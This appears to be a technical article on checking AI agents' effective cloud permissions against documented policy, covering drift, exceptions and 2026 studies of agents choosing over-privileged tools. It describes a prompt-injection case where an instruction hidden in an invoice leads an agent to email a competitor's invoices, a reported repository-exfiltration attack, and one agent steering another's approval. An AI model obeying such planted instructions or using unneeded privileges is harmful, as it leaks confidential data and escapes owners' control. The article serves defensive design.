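| Time between checks | 4-hour grant | 2-day grant | 10-day grant |
|---|---|---|---|
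| 1 day | 83% missed | None missed | None missed |
| 7 days | 98% missed | 71% missed | None missed |
| 90 days | 99.8% missed | 98% missed | 89% missed |

A habit of making temporary grants is easier to detect than a single grant. If developers make five independent two-day grants a year, a weekly check misses all five only about 19% of the time.

The formula assumes that grants come at random times, but emergency grants often don't. A check that runs on Monday mornings will never catch a permission that somebody adds on Saturday and removes on Sunday, and anybody who knows the schedule can deliberately avoid the check. Running checks at unpredictable times prevents this, but if they still average one a week, the chance of missing a two-day grant rises slightly, to about 75%.

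Two days is enough time to copy a payroll file, so alerts have to cover short-lived grants. A scheduled job can also catch some of these grants by recomputing E for every policy version recorded since the last check, as well as the current one.

### What AWS prescribes for agents

The Agentic AI Lens, AWS's design guidance for agents, combines several of these methods. Its *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends an immediate alert when an agent's permissions change, continual automated analysis, and a weekly review of the findings, starting with the most severe. People then conduct and sign off a formal review as often as each agent's risk requires.

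Under the guidance, people answer the questions that software can't, such as whether upcoming work needs an unused permission and whether anyone expected a recent policy change. Reviewers also check whether an agent's access still fits its role in the business. Of these methods, only human review can catch a change in needs, such as the payroll agent's retirement.

AWS warns against reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident, and against using one schedule for every agent. It counts agents that can write to production data as high-risk, which includes the invoice agent because it writes to the ledger. AWS says only that such agents need "frequent" review, so the company has to choose the interval. It can use the timing formula to help choose one after deciding how long it could tolerate an unapproved permission.

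The guidance is weaker on what to compare the permissions with. It relies on usage data and on rules such as the administrator check, and doesn't include a comparison with an approved list of what the agent may do.

### When the document follows the role

According to HashiCorp, a team can resolve drift by overwriting the change or by updating the code to include it. Both are reasonable, but updating the code is nearly always easier because it doesn't carry the risk that removing a permission may break something. Whoever has to clear the findings therefore has an incentive to update the code.

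If the company settles every case of undocumented access by adding it to the document, the document after check $k$ becomes

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup E_k$$

Everything in $E_k$ is then also in $D_{k+1}$, so a repeat of the check passes, however much access the agent has. With weekly checks, somebody would have added deleting invoices and reading exchange rates to the invoice agent's record on day 14, and reading payroll on day 42. The record would list six permissions instead of three, and the agent could still read every salary. This is worse than no check, because the payroll access would now look approved and the next engineer would have less reason to question it.

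The same habit can also remove permissions the agent needs. On day 56, somebody could have cleared the mail finding by deleting "send mail" from the record. The agent would still have been unable to write to suppliers, and no finding would have remained to prompt a repair.

The company can avoid this by treating the document as an approved baseline that only a named owner can change. For the invoice agent, the owner of the baseline is the head of finance, and the engineer who clears the findings can't edit it. Temporary access goes on a separate list of exceptions, each with a reason, an approver and an expiry date. If $X_t$ is the set of exceptions in force on day $t$, the check becomes

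$$E \setminus (D \cup X_t) = \varnothing$$

When an exception expires, it drops out of $X_t$. If the role still has the permission, the check fails even though nobody has edited anything.

IAM can enforce the date as well. On day 12, the developer could have attached a policy that allowed only reading the exchange-rate table, with this condition:

```json
"Condition": {"DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-01-07T00:00:00Z"}}
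```

The statement automatically stops granting access on 7 January. The head of finance would have to decide by then whether the agent should read exchange rates every quarter.

Shen and colleagues go further and recommend a maximum lifetime for all role assignments, such as 90 days. Without a reminder, that would be risky for the invoice agent, because a 90-day grant made on 31 December expires on 31 March, the next day the agent needs it. Expiry suits exceptions, which are meant to be temporary, but baseline permissions need a regular review instead, so that the agent doesn't lose one in the middle of a task.

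A baseline can still grow through many approvals that each made sense. To detect this, the engineer can compare the current baseline with the first one the head of finance signed, using the same two queries as for the role. If there are many additions and no removals, the head of finance should review the whole list, including the permissions she approved herself.

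## What a matching result proves

Suppose the engineer has finished the repairs. The invoice role can now read invoices, write to the ledger, send mail and read exchange rates. The amended access record lists the same four permissions, and both solver queries return nothing. The engineer would like to tell the head of finance that the agent cannot do anything she did not intend. To get from the match to that conclusion, the engineer needs five premises:

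1. The engineer found every identity the agent can act through.
2. The engineer computed the effective permissions correctly.
3. The document states what the agent should be able to do.
4. Permissions that are acceptable singly are also acceptable together.
5. Nothing changes before the agent acts.

If the check missed a credential, the agent would have permissions that the comparison didn't cover. A mistake in combining policies would make E wrong. A change after the check would make the result out of date, so the company has to repeat the check.

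More engineering work makes all of these errors rarer. It does much less to support the premises about the document's content and about combinations of requests, because the comparison uses the document as its standard and tests one request at a time.

### When the document is too broad

If E and D are the same set, they also contain the same unneeded permissions:

$$E = D \;\Rightarrow\; E \setminus N = D \setminus N$$

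Suppose the head of finance signed a record that let the agent "manage invoices", and an engineer translated this into permission for every storage action on the invoice bucket. The comparison would pass even though the agent could delete invoices, because the record would allow it, and a colleague who asked why a bookkeeping agent can do that would be shown the signed approval.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a working system with permissions that nobody could justify. Their agents carried out Know Your Customer checks, which establish an applicant's identity, for a US consumer credit product. The earlier process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day.

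The agents' tools retrieved credit-bureau records, verified documents and looked up policies. The tools ran under service accounts with far more permissions than any single case required, because the IAM process could not tie a credential to one agent's task. Access reviews then found permissions that no role justified. The excess permissions counted as a control failure even though nobody had misused a tool.

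The review process was designed for employees with defined job duties, and nobody had defined the agents' duties that way. As with drift, writing a justification afterwards to fit the accounts would make the next comparison pass without reducing what the agents can do.

According to Guda and colleagues, a regulated company must be able to show an auditor that its agent "could not have exceeded its mandate". Logs cannot show this, because they record only what the agent did. Comparing the agent's effective permissions with its documented policy can help, but only if somebody has written the mandate down and kept it narrow. The study is the builders' own account of one deployment and doesn't count the excess permissions, so it is evidence that they occur in practice but not of how common they are.

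They also argue that an agent with tools beyond those covered by its instructions already breaches the EU AI Act. That reading is debatable because the provision they cite requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to keep use within the instructions, which leaves room for measures other than narrower permissions.

The same deployment also had a superseded policy in the agents' policy store, so the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Internal audit or routine observation found the problem, rather than an attack test. The policy governed the agents' decisions, not their permissions, but an access record can become outdated in the same way, and a role that matches an outdated record will be wrong too.

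An engineer therefore has to check the access record against the agent's job. The record can list the task each permission serves, and the engineer can remove one permission at a time in staging and rerun the tasks. If no task fails over enough runs, the permission probably doesn't belong in the record.

This test can still miss a permission that is broader than the agent needs. Removing mail access would stop the agent from writing to suppliers, so the test would support keeping it, even though the agent doesn't need to write to everybody.

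### What agents do with permissions they do not need

An over-broad document would matter less if agents reliably chose the narrowest way to do a task. Three studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. In one test, the model chose among 20 skills, or instruction folders, and broader skills could often do the job too. In the other, the model received a skill's full document, including its limits, and chose tools. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices. In most failures, the model chose broader access than the request required. In the rest, its answer was empty or unreadable.

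Every model failed on at least 75% of the skill choices when the wording of the request suggested a broader scope than the task needed, but on at most 16.7% when it made the necessary authority fairly explicit.

Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, so the limits have to be enforced outside the model. Their results support this, but the failure rates may exaggerate the danger. Nobody told the models to prefer low-privilege skills. In the second test, any tool outside the minimal set counted as over-privileged, even if it was harmless. The models also only named their choices, without acting on them.

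The 544 scenarios by Yang and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because every tool in them could do the job alone. Six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In one small model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In another, over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5%. Training aimed directly at low-privilege choices worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27%.

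Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", or an instruction to follow least privilege, or both. As in the original study, each of the three low-privilege tools failed on the first call, but it would have succeeded on a second. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

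| Added to the prompt | Used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones | Used one only after trying all three | Finished without one | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of a high-privilege tool. The instruction advising a retry at the same privilege level prevented it more often. Even with the best of these prompts, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a high-privilege tool.

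Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the five, for a different reason. With nothing added, it escalated early in 1.5% of scenarios but finished only 19.9% of them, because it usually tried each low-privilege tool once and then reported the failure. This outcome is safe for permissions, but it leaves the company's task unfinished.

The tools in these experiments were simulated, and newer models may choose better. But the results suggest it is unwise to leave a permission the agent doesn't need in the documented policy on the assumption that the agent won't use it.

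### Harmless permissions that combine

Two of the invoice agent's four approved permissions together let it send confidential data out of the company. It can read invoices and then email them to someone outside, which neither permission would allow alone.

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice, telling the agent to reply with a competitor's last ten invoices. If the agent obeys, it reads ten files and sends one message. IAM allows all eleven requests, and the access record covers them. The supplier learns its competitor's prices and bank details. Limiting mail to registered suppliers wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker is a registered supplier.

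The comparison can't detect this, because D is a set of permitted requests. If every request in a sequence $r_1, \dots, r_k$ belongs to D, the sequence passes. The company wants to forbid the sequence but allow each request in it, since the agent has to read invoices every day and sometimes has to write to suppliers. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. IAM can't enforce that distinction here, because it evaluates the mail request without any record of what the agent has read.

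In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack of this kind, in which an instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. They propose tracking whether a session has had access to untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside, and refusing any permission that would add the third. The record remains after a permission is given back, because the model's context may still contain what it read.

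The invoice agent could not run as designed under this rule, because its ordinary work combines all three. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would block some legitimate work unless an owner approved an exception. They have illustrated the scheme with a simulation but have not yet built it.

### Influence over other agents

Dangerous combinations can also involve several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses two kinds of power. An agent that cannot read sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it. An agent may also influence how other agents use their own permissions.

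In one hypothetical example, one agent requests a release and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent can write to the queue of evidence that the deciding agent reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request. An engineer who compared each agent's permissions with its own document could still find that both match.

Parisel's method looks for such pairs. It treats agent U as able to influence agent V if U can write to a resource that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions are far enough apart in the company. The distance between two resources is

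$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2k+1)}$$

where $k$ is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the lowest unit that contains both, and $F$ is a factor between 1 and 2 that increases with sensitivity. In the example, the requesting agent can write a market-risk report in Finance, and the deciding agent can read a deployment policy in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, one level below the top, so $k$ is 1. With $F$ at 1.75, the distance is about 0.219, which is exactly the threshold Parisel sets. The permissions of each agent, even with those of the agents it can influence, stay within a separate limit of 0.5, so only the check on pairs reveals the problem.

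Parisel describes the method as a conservative screen. A flagged pair needs review, but this doesn't prove that one agent can control the other. The distance depends on where resources are in the company, not on how much harm an action could do, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. He tests the method only on invented agents. He also says that least privilege "remains necessary". His calculation needs a correct list of each agent's permissions.

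### Controlling effects instead of interfaces

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes defining an agent's authority by its effects instead of by the services it may call. These effects are what the agent reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes, and how much it spends. The invoice agent's record could then permit it to disclose an invoice only to the supplier that sent it, which would forbid the leak to a competitor.

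They would also apply limits to the whole task. If two agents on a task may each make one purchase, they can make two in total, even though the user wanted only one.

To enforce such rules, a company needs an accurate description of what each tool call does, and labels that stay with data as the model summarises or combines it. Wei and Xiong prove that their checks would catch forbidden effects if those descriptions are true, but a tool that does more than described would still get through. None of the 55 recent systems they examined covered every part of their model, and they have not measured their own system in operation. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise identifies limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while the agent runs.

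The invoice engineer can get part of the benefit with existing tools. The engineer moves permission to send mail from the agent's role to a small program with its own role. The agent can send this program only an invoice number and a code for one of a few standard problems. The program looks up the supplier that sent the invoice and fills in a fixed letter. The agent can no longer choose the recipient or attach files, so the hidden instruction can't make it mail out a competitor's invoice.

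The access record then lists "notify a supplier of a problem with its own invoice" instead of "send mail". The next comparison has to include a check that the agent can't send mail by any other route, and somebody has to review the program's code. The agent can no longer answer unusual questions from suppliers, so a person has to.

### A limit that does not depend on the model

An agent whose permissions match its documented policy can still do serious harm by combining what those permissions allow or by influencing others. The check is still useful because it limits what the agent can do directly. Once the payroll permission is removed, IAM denies the role's request for a salary file whether the model is working correctly, making a mistake or following an attacker's instructions.

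No test of the model's behaviour gives that assurance. Even if an agent chose correctly in all 544 scenarios, its error rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 0.55%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles 200 tasks a day would make about one error a day.

The rate of over-privileged choices may also change with small details of the setup. Llama-3.1-8B made such choices in 55.9% of the scenarios in the original study, but in 12.9% when Parkinson and colleagues reran them. Adding an irrelevant note about response times to each tool's description raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate from 18.6% to 30.7%, even though the note doesn't affect what IAM allows.

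Critics are right that an agent limited to its documented permissions can still choose badly among the actions they allow. But critics need this limit too, because an effect rule on mail fails if the agent can bypass it with a second mail credential. Zhou and Zhang recommend evaluating both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects remain possible, and a company needs both kinds of evidence.

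A match is stronger evidence against some risks than others. It is strong evidence that the invoice agent can't read payroll, because the agent doesn't need payroll data and IAM can refuse every request for it. But the agent has to read invoices to do its job, so a match is weak evidence that it won't misuse them. The engineer therefore tells the head of finance that, on the day of the check, the agent's known identities could do only what her record lists. The engineer also asks her to approve separately what the agent may do with the invoices it reads.
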